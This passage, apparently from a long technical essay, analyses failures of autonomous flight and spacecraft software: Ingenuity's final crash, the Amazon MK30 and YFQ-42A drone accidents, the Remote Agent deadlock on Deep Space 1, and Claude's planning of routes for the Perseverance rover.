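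The ripples violated both assumptions about the ground. Because they sloped, the altimeter's reading did not apply to every feature in view, and the smooth sand between them offered little to track. Grip's account of Flight 6 lists sand ripples among the features the software could use, but they are poorer landmarks than scattered stones. The software can detect motion across a long, straight crest but hardly any along it, and neighbouring crests look much alike.

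JPL knew the terrain along Ingenuity's route was changing. Before Flight 34, engineers had updated the software to avoid hazards when landing and to correct a navigation error over uneven ground, but the update could not make up for the lack of visible texture in the sand.

There were also warnings just before the crash. In SpaceNews's report on a December 2024 team briefing, chief engineer Travis Brown said the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, though still within the range seen on past flights. On Flight 71 the trouble triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for, but seemed undamaged.

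The decision to fly again is easier to criticise in hindsight. Flight 72 was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter and find its location. Ingenuity could leave the sand only by flying, so any further flight had to start over the same bland terrain. Nobody was at risk, and the helicopter had long since met its original goals. An airline could not extend an aircraft's use in this way, but doing so gave the experimental helicopter 67 more flights than planned.

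### Flight 72, second by second

The flight on 18 January 2024 lasted about half a minute. The reconstruction combines data received during the flight with the investigators' conclusions from photographs and structural analysis.

| Time after take-off | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 seconds | Ingenuity climbs to 12 metres, hovers and takes pictures | Flight data |
| 19 seconds | It starts to descend | Flight data |
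| About 20 seconds | The navigation system can't find enough features to track | Flight data |
| Until touchdown | Navigation errors let the helicopter build up sideways speed | Inferred from later photographs |
| Touchdown | It hits the slope of a ripple hard, then pitches and rolls. All four rotor blades snap about a third of the way from the tip | Most likely scenario |
| Immediately afterwards | The unbalanced rotor shakes violently and tears off the rest of one blade. The motors draw too much power and communications fail | Most likely scenario |
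| By 32 seconds | Ingenuity is on the ground and silent | Flight data |

A small tilt error is enough to spoil a landing after 12 seconds without enough visual features. If the software's estimate of the helicopter's tilt is wrong by one degree, the software counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration. On Mars, where gravity is 3.7 metres per second squared, this false acceleration is about 0.065 metres per second squared. After 12 seconds, the speed estimate is wrong by almost 0.8 metres per second, while the landing gear was designed for a sideways speed of only about 0.5. The altimeter could still measure height, but not sideways motion.

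Ingenuity's blades could have broken without touching the ground. A spinning rotor resists being tilted, as a gyroscope does, and this resistance bends the blades. Tilting Ingenuity's rotor at 60 degrees per second while it spun at 2,500 revolutions per minute would accelerate the blade tips up and down at more than 30 times Earth's gravity.

### An investigation without a flight recorder

Grip said the investigators had no "black boxes or eyewitnesses". Communications resumed within two days, but the pictures showing the severe damage took six days to arrive. According to JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends*, the Perseverance rover was at first too far away to photograph the helicopter. The team therefore had Ingenuity photograph its blades' shadows on the sand. In late February the rover photographed part of a blade lying about 15 metres from the helicopter.

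Project officials first suspected that the blades had struck the ground. They dropped this explanation because all four blades had broken at about the same point, which suggested similar loads on each. A structural analysis confirmed that the blades were weak at this point. Marks in the sand showed that the helicopter had bounced and ploughed through the surface, throwing sand off its landing gear. Flight 71 had left similar signs, and its sideways speed was known, so the investigators inferred that Flight 72 had also landed fast and sideways.

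JPL calls this sequence the most likely of several that fit the data. Grip said at the briefing that the team could not determine the exact order of events around touchdown. Fatigue from earlier flights may have weakened the blades, or Flight 71 may have caused damage that nobody saw. The blades may also have broken just before landing rather than just after.

These alternatives affect the explanation of the broken blades more than that of the navigation failure. The loss of features appears in the flight data, and the two previous flights showed the same problem developing. Hidden damage from Flight 71 would also have resulted from poor navigation, which caused that flight's hard landing. The navigation failure would have been incidental only if fatigue alone broke the blades in the air, and the marks of a fast sideways landing make that less likely. Grip gave the root cause as degraded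 navigation over "visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep local slopes.

The December briefing came before the detailed technical report, which JPL then expected to publish within weeks. The full report on the final flight, dated 2026, is now public in JPL's repository.

### How a vehicle can detect that it has left its domain

The failure came from using conventional software in conditions it was not designed for. To prevent this, a vehicle needs to recognise unsuitable conditions while it can still respond safely. Feature tracking offers at least three signals of such conditions, each of which misses different problems.

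The simplest measure is the number of features and how widely they are spread across the picture. A falling count would have revealed the problem on Flight 72, but not the one on Flight 6, because the ground there had plenty of texture and only the timestamps were wrong.

The difference between predicted and measured positions can reveal that kind of fault, but only when there are features to compare. Engineers divide the difference by the spread they expect from normal sensor noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, a result above 3 should occur about three times in a thousand, so a long run of such results means something is wrong with the sensors, the timing or the assumptions about the ground.

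A Kalman filter also calculates how uncertain its estimate is, and this uncertainty grows when measurements stop. The vehicle could compare it with the speed at which landing becomes unsafe. With a one-degree tilt error, the speed error passes 0.5 metres per second after about 8 seconds. Landing from 12 metres in that time would have required an average descent speed of 1.5 metres per second, but Ingenuity's actual descent took up to 13 seconds. An alarm would therefore have had to trigger while the number of visible features was falling but still sufficient, because once they had gone it would have been too late for a normal landing.

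The vehicle must also have a safe response. On the X-62A, the monitor could hand control to a pilot or start a recovery turn. On Flight 71, Ingenuity made an emergency landing, which is a poor fallback when the helicopter has lost track of its sideways speed. Losing the visual features disabled both normal flight and the fallback, making it a common-cause failure. A better fallback might be to return to the last place where the camera had enough features to track, or to use a second sensor that does not need visible texture.

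Operators can watch for the same problem between flights, but they need a fixed standard. Brown remarked that Flight 70 was still within past experience, but that standard loosens with each flight over slightly poorer terrain. Comparing the feature count with the level the designers had assumed would avoid this.

### Designs for later Mars aircraft

The investigators recommended navigation that works over terrain with few features, and more robust handling of flight data when something goes wrong. The second recommendation would be more useful for investigating a future accident than for helping a helicopter land safely.

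*Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes navigation software that handles slopes better, written for the proposed Mars Science Helicopter, which would be larger than Ingenuity. The software uses the laser to set the distance to one tracked feature, instead of assuming that every feature lies on a flat plane at the measured height. The laser matters most at constant speed, because a camera alone cannot distinguish slow flight close to the ground from fast flight higher up, and inertial sensors can help only when the helicopter speeds up, slows down or turns.

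In that design, the helicopter enters the atmosphere behind a heatshield, which drops away as high as 12,000 metres above the ground. The camera can then start tracking features. The vision system later guides a jetpack to a hover at 200 metres, where the helicopter takes off. The method handles terrain of any shape without a prior map, but it still needs features to track, so it helps more with the steepness of the ripples than with their lack of features.

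According to an essay in The Space Review, the problem that grounded Ingenuity will be "relatively easy to overcome". That is plausible for a bigger aircraft, which has room for more sensors. Mars Chopper, a concept that former Ingenuity engineers are studying, would weigh about 20 times as much as Ingenuity and carry 5 kilograms of payload. It would also fly up to 3 kilometres in a Martian day, so it would reach new kinds of terrain much sooner.

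NASA announced its next Mars helicopter mission, SkyFall, in March 2026. JPL's *NASA's SkyFall Helicopters at Work (Artist's Concept)* describes three aircraft, each with four instruments, expected to launch in late 2028. According to JPL's *NASA's SkyFall Mars Helicopters* (2026), they are to be released in mid-air, then scout landing sites for astronauts and map underground ice. Ingenuity's operators had inspected the ground with the rover before its first flights, but the SkyFall helicopters will have to navigate and land on their first flight, whatever the ground below looks like.

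## Drone crashes traced to conventional software, the Amazon MK30 and the YFQ-42A

Ingenuity crashed over terrain its software was not designed for. On Earth, new software caused three drones to crash during test flights. Two were Amazon MK30 delivery drones, which crashed within minutes of each other in December 2024 after a software update. The third was a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed combat jet that General Atomics built for the US Air Force. It crashed in April 2026 while flying with a newly designed autopilot. No published account attributes any of the three crashes to a learned component.

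### Two drones that cut their own power

The MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like an aeroplane and drops parcels of up to 5 pounds from about 13 feet. It flies the whole trip without a pilot. On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing a software upgrade at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the first drone delivered a package to a dummy house, returned to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet it cut power to all six propellers and crashed. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same from 183 feet.

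In investigation WPR25LA063, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause of the in-flight loss of engine power as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the text reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The software had registered a landing that had not happened, so it stopped the propellers in the air. Stopping them after touchdown is a safety function, since spinning blades on the ground can injure people. STPA, the hazard analysis that Hobbs and colleagues applied to the X-62A, is designed to find commands like this one, which are correct in one situation and dangerous in another.

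The altitude came from a lidar, a sensor that times how long a pulse of light takes to reach the ground and return:

height = speed of light × travel time / 2.

At 217 feet (66 metres), a lidar pulse's echo from the ground takes 0.44 microseconds to return. A raindrop or speck of dust one metre below the drone returns a much weaker echo after about 7 nanoseconds, and the software has to determine which echo came from the ground. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, the update had increased the sensors' sensitivity. Higher sensitivity helps a lidar detect dark ground that reflects little light, but it also makes the lidar detect more faint echoes from anything in the air between the drone and the ground.

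### The dispute over rain and landing switches

Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and, citing NTSB documents, that the update had made their lidars more prone to error in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, however, states that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The NTSB record lists visual weather conditions, but that category describes visibility and cloud, so it doesn't rule out light rain. Both accounts could be accurate if a light shower missed the nearest weather station, though that is a guess.

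Whether rain triggered the error affects how easily Amazon could have caught it. If it did, the new software could have passed every dry-weather test. If there was no rain, the update produced a wrong altitude in ordinary conditions, and fairly simple tests should have exposed the fault. Amazon later said that dust near Phoenix could cause a similar problem, making altitude data inaccurate in "extremely rare cases". It paused deliveries on 17 January 2025 to update the software and said the December crashes were not the main reason.

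The second dispute is about squat switches, which Amazon removed from the MK30. The previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two of these switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushes in at touchdown. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Three people told Bloomberg that a backup of this kind might have prevented the crashes.

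Amazon called the report "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. It also said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors. Amazon's general point has some merit. If mud jammed both switches in the pressed position, they would outvote a correct lidar, and a switch that failed to close could leave the propellers running on the ground. But the MK27's reported design would have handled this failure, because nothing presses a squat switch at 217 feet and the two switches would have outvoted the lidar. Amazon's remedy uses the same principle, combining several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause a crash. The FAA approved the changes on 12 March 2025, and deliveries resumed in April.

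### Why a second sensor may add little

A second lidar beside the first would have protected the MK30 much less than a switch, because rain or dust under the drone would affect both lidars. Suppose a sensor fails once in 10,000 hours, so that its probability of failing in a given hour, p, is 0.0001. If β is the share of failures whose cause strikes every sensor at once, the probability that two sensors fail in the same hour is roughly

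βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With no shared causes, only the squared term remains. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the first term is about a thousand times as large as the squared term.

| Arrangement | All failures independent | One failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor fails | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 10,000 hours |
| Two sensors both fail | Once in 100 million hours | Once in about 100,000 hours |
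| At least two of three fail | Once in about 33 million hours | Once in about 100,000 hours |
| Three sensors all fail | Once in a trillion hours | Once in about 100,000 hours |

In the right-hand column, a third sensor brings almost no benefit. Making each sensor ten times as reliable improves a pair's reliability only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the sensors failed independently. Reducing the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth also improves it about tenfold, and engineers do this by choosing sensors that work on different physical principles. But β is hard to measure because shared failures are rare and often have causes the designers did not anticipate.

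Every MK30 with the same software update had the same fault, so a second drone could not serve as a check on the first. Two drones crashed within four minutes, which was strong evidence that the fault was in their shared software.

### Testing an update

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. For drone software, engineers can replay sensor recordings from past flights through the new version and compare its decisions with the old version's. They can also check rules that should hold for any version. For example, given the fall time above, a drone at 217 feet cannot be on the ground one second later, so the software should reject a landing signal that implies it is.

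Replaying old recordings might not have revealed the problem. If the update made the lidar more sensitive, as reported, the sensor would have passed on faint echoes that the old setting discarded. Recordings made with the old setting would not contain those echoes, so the new software could have passed the whole replay without being tested on them. To test the change, engineers would need raw signals, a realistic model of rain and dust, or real flights. Real flights are safest with one aircraft at a time, with staff examining the data from each flight before the next take-off.

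A flight to validate an update to a Malloy Aeronautics drone's flight control software also went wrong, at White Waltham Airfield on 2 April 2024. The drone climbed, veered off course and was damaged beyond economic repair, according to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator.

### Two drones and one crane

Drones in a fleet also share maps. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on commercial flights from Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same crane nine minutes apart. The NTSB's narratives, reproduced in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025), provide a fairly exact timeline.

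| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site about 1.25 miles from Amazon's delivery centre |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane crew raises the boom |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
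| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with it about 160 feet east of the crane |
| About midday | The second of the day's two scans is due |

The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane reached about 197 feet. The crane operator estimated that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet, although the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. Both batteries caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

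The drones' route was clear at 06:58 but blocked an hour later. With two scans a day, an obstacle can go unnoticed for about five hours. Scanning every two and a half hours would have put a scan at about 09:28, in time to stop both flights. A simpler precaution, holding all departures until staff know why a drone has stopped sending data, would have prevented at least the second collision, because the second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first stopped sending data.

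The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, an American pilots' group, told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle seemed to indicate "a systemic problem". *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Amazon paused Arizona deliveries on the Thursday, completed an internal review and planned to resume on the Friday. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index of the agency's records, lists a factual report but no probable cause for the first collision. According to FLYING, the MK30 is designed to land in a clear spot when it encounters an unexpected obstacle. Neither drone avoided the boom, and the NTSB narratives do not explain why.

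Bad obstacle data can also cause a single drone to crash. A Pyka Pelican Cargo, a larger uncrewed freight aircraft, hit a tree while landing on a test flight in West Virginia. According to NTSB Reports (2026), someone had entered the wrong obstacle height during mission planning. The NTSB also noted that the aircraft had no lidar or similar sensor, which could have detected the tree and triggered an abort.

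MK30 drones have repeatedly hit overhead cables. Two did so while climbing away from deliveries. In November 2025, one clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, and made a controlled emergency landing. On 20 November 2026, another hit a fibre-optic cable in a Detroit suburb. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* reports that the drone lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's roof. Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that the FAA has opened an investigation.

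### A wrong weight and centre of gravity

General Atomics' YFQ-42A is one of two designs in the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gives the cause as an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, reviewed the accident jointly with the Air Force, and resumed flights by 21 May.

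In the Aviation Week article *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, contrasts its standard autopilot, which has flown about 9.3 million hours on slower drones, with the new one, designed for hard manoeuvres. The new autopilot had made only about 43 flights, and the standard one's long record was no evidence that the new one was reliable.

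Trimble calls the new design a non-linear inversion autopilot. Such an autopilot contains a mathematical model of the aircraft and works backwards from the motion it wants to the control deflection that should produce it. In simplified form, for the up-and-down rotation of the nose,

deflection = (I × wanted rotational acceleration − predicted moment) / control effectiveness,

where I is the aircraft's resistance to rotation, the predicted moment is the twisting force the model expects from the air, and control effectiveness is the moment each degree of deflection adds. If the real centre of gravity is a distance d from where the model places it, the lift L adds a moment L × d that the formula leaves out. Take a lift of 30,000 newtons, an error of 10 centimetres and a value for I of 10,000 kilogram metres squared. The unwanted acceleration is 0.3 radians per second squared, so after one uncorrected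 second the nose would be swinging at 17 degrees per second. A weight error matters too. An autopilot that assumes a weight 10 per cent too low will ask for 10 per cent too little lift, and the aircraft will accelerate downwards at a tenth of gravity.

These numbers are only illustrations. Feedback from motion sensors normally corrects much of such an error, and General Atomics has not disclosed how large the error was or why feedback did not prevent the crash. It also has not said whether the cause was a coding error or bad input data. A coding error calls for better software tests, while bad data calls for an independent check, such as comparing the calculated weight with the aircraft's acceleration along the runway.

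Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) distinguishes two layers of software. The flight autonomy software, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. Above it, mission autonomy software from Shield AI and Collins Aerospace acts as the "AI pilot", choosing manoeuvres to carry out a human operator's directions. The fault was in the autopilot, not the "AI pilot". On the X-62A, run-time assurance protected the aircraft from its learned pilots by handing control to trusted conventional software. This handover would help little if the trusted software had the wrong centre of gravity.

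### Accepting crashes during tests

In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, presents the crash as support for the service's strategy of accepting risk in acquisition and testing "instead of operational risk", so that aircraft reach the force sooner. The programme loses one airframe and six weeks when a drone crashes in the desert with nobody on board, while the same fault in service could endanger crewed fighters flying in formation with it. Helfrich also noted that an exercise with the YFQ-44A went ahead in the week of the crash. Buying two designs protects the programme against a common-cause failure, since a fault in one aircraft's autopilot need not ground the other.

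Amazon has defended its test losses in much the same way. "We expect incidents like these to occur in those tests," it said in a statement reproduced by Drone News Africa. Some of its tests are deliberately hard. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on another MK30 accident, in February 2025, describes how testers put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone overhead to test whether the MK30 could find a safe place to land.

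The argument works for faults that only flight can reveal, but it is weaker for faults that a simulation or ground check would have found. A wrong weight might well be one of the latter, but outsiders cannot tell without a published account of the fault. Helfrich's claim that the response to the crash "validates our approach" is also little evidence for the strategy, because a test series without a crash would presumably have counted in its favour too.

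Taking risks in testing reduces the risk in operations only if there are enough flights to expose the faults before the aircraft enter service. Even 43 flights without a crash would have ruled out only crash rates above about 7 per cent per flight, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Yet General Atomics had built several aircraft in low-rate production before the accident, and the Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies in June, about four weeks after the YFQ-42A resumed flying. Later flights add evidence, but each fault they reveal will need fixing in a larger fleet.

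The programme advanced considerably between the crash and December 2026. *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force received an FQ-42, its name for the production version, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September. The YFQ-44A fired its first missile in July and the YFQ-42A in November, both at digital targets. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both types will take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December, and that the Air Force plans to release only "limited details" about it. The stated goal in June was more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) gives a larger figure of at least 500 by 2032.

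### Counting such crashes as AI incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. The monitor's entry on the December 2024 crashes, *Amazon Drone Incident*, attributes them to "an AI malfunction". The stated reasons are that the drones are autonomous AI systems that use sensors and software to make decisions in real time, and that their malfunction destroyed property. The entry labels its summary and this reasoning as AI-generated, and a notice warns readers not to treat them as the OECD's official view. The entry also presents the rain as fact, although FLYING's account of the final report contradicts this.

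There is a reasonable case for counting the crashes as AI failures. The MK30 acted without a human decision, and a falling drone endangers people below whether the fault came from a programmer or a training procedure. The cause is often unknown when an incident is first reported, so a register limited to incidents with a proven learned component would miss many cases. The lessons about updates and about backups that fail together also apply to learned systems.

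But a definition based on autonomy would also make the YFQ-42A crash an AI incident, even though the faulty autopilot was separate from the AI pilot. It would include the failure of any older autopilot that adjusts an aircraft's controls by itself. A register using this definition would therefore give a misleading estimate of how often neural networks fail in flight. Labeling a crash an AI incident can also suggest the wrong remedy. More training data would not have corrected the MK30's altitude error, but a landing switch or a plausibility check might have.

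A register could avoid most of this by recording how much the vehicle decided by itself separately from which part failed. It would then list the MK30 losses at Pendleton as failures of a highly autonomous vehicle caused by a conventional software update. The YFQ-42A entry would be similar, with a new autopilot as the cause. For the crane collisions, the failed part would have to be left open until investigators establish whether the MK30's obstacle detection should have detected the boom.

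## AI planners for spacecraft, from Deep Space 1 to Perseverance

A spacecraft planner decides what the vehicle will do over the coming hours or days. On most missions, people do this work and send the spacecraft a timed list of commands. In May 1999, NASA let the Remote Agent, an AI program running on board the experimental probe Deep Space 1, plan and command part of the probe's flight. The program got stuck in less than a day because of a timing fault in its code. In December 2025, the Perseverance rover completed two drives on Mars along routes planned by Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. Unlike the Remote Agent, which had no learned component, Claude is a learned model, but it ran on Earth, so engineers could inspect its plans before the rover moved.

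### Goals instead of commands

Operators gave the Remote Agent goals, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine for 90 per cent of the week, and the software worked out the commands. As Bernard, Gamble and colleagues explain in *Remote Agent Experiment*, NASA's report on the test, it had three main parts:

- The planner built a schedule. It started with an incomplete plan, added activities and constraints (the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it), and backtracked when they conflicted.
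- The executive turned the schedule into commands, ran several tasks at once and checked that each had the intended effect.
- The fault diagnoser, called Livingstone, compared commands and sensor readings with a model of each component to work out what had failed.

In one simulated fault, a thruster valve stuck closed. The resulting error in the spacecraft's orientation could have come from either of two valves, so Livingstone recommended a control mode that would work whichever one was stuck.

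All three parts applied general search procedures to descriptions of the spacecraft that engineers had written by hand. The team also made it possible to disable the Remote Agent completely with a single command, either from the ground or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection. The fault protection reacted slightly later than the Remote Agent, so it would step in only if the Remote Agent failed to fix a problem. This was run-time assurance, much like the X-62A's safety trips.

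### How two processes came to wait for each other

The experiment began at 11:04 Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999. Around seven the next morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The executive was stuck, but the rest of the software was running and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger.

The executive consisted of many processes that shared one processor. A scheduler switched between them at moments the programmers did not control. Some processes coordinated by sending each other signals, and each type of signal had a counter that went up by one whenever a process sent it. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, give a simplified version of the faulty code. One process, here called A, repeated four steps:

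1. Compare the counter for signal 1 with the value stored last time.
2. If they are equal, no new signal has arrived, so sleep until the next one.
3. Store the counter's current value.
4. Send signal 2.

Another process, B, sent signal 1 but depended on signal 2 to wake it. The counter was meant to keep A from missing any signal that arrived while A was busy. It worked if B sent signal 1 before A's comparison, and B could also wake A once A was asleep. The fault occurred when B sent signal 1 in the brief gap between A's comparison and A falling asleep. The counter values below are illustrative.

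| Moment | Process A | Process B | Counter for signal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares 7 with 7, so it is due to sleep | Ready to run | 7 |
| 2 | On hold, because the scheduler has switched to B | Sends signal 1, but no process is asleep to receive it | 8 |
| 3 | Still on hold | Sleeps until signal 2 | 8 |
| 4 | Resumes and sleeps until the next signal 1 | Asleep | 8 |

A was now waiting for a signal that only B could send, and B for one that only A could send. Programmers call this a deadlock. The underlying fault is a race condition, in which the result depends on which process reaches a certain point first.

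The fix is to put A's comparison and the start of its sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt. B can then send signal 1 only before the comparison, when A will see the new count, or after A has fallen asleep, when the signal will wake it.

### Model checking had found the same mistake in 1997

Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had examined another part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN. A model checker is a formal verification tool that explores every order in which the processes in a model can take their steps. Two processes with ten steps each can interleave in

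20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways,

and one test run follows only one of them. SPIN does not have to replay every order from the start, because many orders lead to the same state and it needs to explore each state only once. The group's models had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and each check took at most 20 seconds.

Writing the models took much longer, about 12 person-weeks. The group reduced some 3,000 lines of Lisp, the language of the Remote Agent, to 500 lines in SPIN's language by leaving out most details and including only a few tasks. They did not prove that this simplification preserved every error, so finding no errors in the model would not have guaranteed that the real code was correct. But every error they did find in the model was also in the Lisp program.

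Havelund and colleagues found five errors. One was in a process that monitored whether the spacecraft was still in the state that running tasks depended on. The process checked for new events and went to sleep if it found none. If something broke between the check and the sleep, the monitor would miss it. Havelund and colleagues call this error "isomorphic" to the one that later stopped the Remote Agent in flight. They had proposed the same remedy for the earlier error, a critical section around the test and the wait.

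The 1997 study had ended before programmers wrote the code that failed in flight. The study was meant to evaluate model checking, not to approve the Remote Agent for flight, and the group was not assigned to examine the rest of the executive and lacked the resources to do so. Searching the new code for the same pattern, a test followed by an unprotected wait, would have taken much less work than another full study and might have found the fault.

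### Why 300 hours of tests missed it

The fault never appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests or in thousands of earlier races on ground computers. If there were 3,000 of those races, the calculation used earlier for flight hours shows that the true rate could still have been as high as one deadlock per 1,000 races, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, 300 races in flight would have had about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one deadlock.

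Even that bound assumes that timing in flight matches timing on the ground. Scheduling is very sensitive to the operating system and the other tasks running, and most tests ran on computers quite unlike the spacecraft's.

| Test platform | Similarity to the spacecraft | Maximum speed | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Lowest | 35 times real time | 269, planner only |
| Ordinary PowerPC computers | Very low | 7 times real time | More than 300 |
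| Flight processor with the mission's simulators | Medium | Real time | 10 |
| Two rigs with spare flight hardware | High | Real time | 12 |

The team reasoned that results from simple platforms would carry over because the Remote Agent exchanged the same messages with the flight software on every platform. That is a good reason to trust the tests of its logic, but not of its timing. Testing on the realistic rigs was slow, with only ten tests completed in four weeks on one of them. Bernard and colleagues also concede that the tests focused on the descriptions of the spacecraft and exercised the underlying programs only as a side effect.

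The planner's tests had a different gap, which the team found before the experiment began. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) explain that the test cases covered every pair of parameter values, but one problem depended on three durations together: the engine's start-up, the wait for the next navigation pictures and the turn towards the first asteroid. If each duration has ten possible values, 100 tests can cover every pair but leave 900 of the 1,000 three-way combinations untested. The tests were also based on the assumption that turns took no more than 20 minutes, when some took over an hour.

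With little time left, the team used its knowledge of the program to identify 25 moments at which a new plan would have to have a different structure, and ran 88 tests at and around them. The tests found two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to finish in time at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times. Hundreds of automatically generated tests had missed these problems. The team prepared a procedure for cases where the planner ran out of time.

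### Diagnosis, a second attempt and a lost message

Although its plan was stuck, the executive still accepted simple commands. The team used these to collect information before ending the experiment, and by late Tuesday afternoon they had found the missing critical section. The Remote Agent had met about 70 per cent of its objectives by then. Overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the rest.

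The team also wrote a fix, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had undergone little testing and another deadlock in the next six hours was very unlikely. They preferred the risk of a known, rare fault to the risk of an unknown one, a reasonable choice given what a software update did to Amazon's drones. The team prepared a procedure that would save most of the objectives if the deadlock recurred.

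The new scenario ran on Friday 21 May and completed the remaining objectives. When it was time to start the ion engine, a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, so the agent's record of the engine was wrong. The error turned out to be harmless. Sending such messages repeatedly would have prevented it, but the team had considered that unnecessary for an experiment.

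NASA reports that the Remote Agent achieved 100 per cent of its objectives, which included making a plan on board and recovering from a fault. The team counted each objective as met once the Remote Agent had demonstrated it, so the figure doesn't measure how reliable the software was.

That same Friday, the Ames group received the executive's source code and a challenge to find the error by formal methods, without being told where it was. Some members selected about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a model from those lines without knowing what their colleagues suspected. By Sunday morning their tool, Java PathFinder, had reported the deadlock.

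The group worked so quickly partly because its members knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise shows that model checking can quickly confirm a suspicion about a short piece of code. Finding the fault in the whole program without hints would have been harder.

### Routes written by a language model

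Planning software is now routine on Mars. Perseverance has used its On Board Planner since 5 October 2023 to adjust its schedule to current conditions and to how long activities actually take, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent.

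People still planned the driving routes. They set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Claude set the waypoints for drives of 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December.

Claude received images from HiRISE, a camera on a Mars orbiter, and terrain slope data. It used these to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and to plot a path around the hazards. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, then critiqued and revised it.

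It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a text format that NASA developed for an earlier generation of Mars rovers. Labels in the text identify each item, so a computer can easily check whether a command is complete and correctly formatted, but a command that passes this check can still send the rover somewhere unsafe.

Having the model review its own work is a weak safeguard. If Claude overlooks a hazard because the orbital images do not show it, its review will miss the hazard too, just as a second lidar on the MK30 would have had the same weakness as the first. Later checks therefore had to use other information.

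### What each check could catch

JPL ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's expected positions and predicted hazards. The 500,000 variables are quantities in the simulation, not separate test conditions, and the accuracy of the predictions depends on how accurately the simulation models the ground.

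On the first day of the Remote Agent experiment, the planner on Deep Space 1 searched for a plan in an unexpectedly roundabout way. The cause was a file of asteroid targets that differed between the spacecraft and the ground computer, so the two identical planners were solving slightly different problems.

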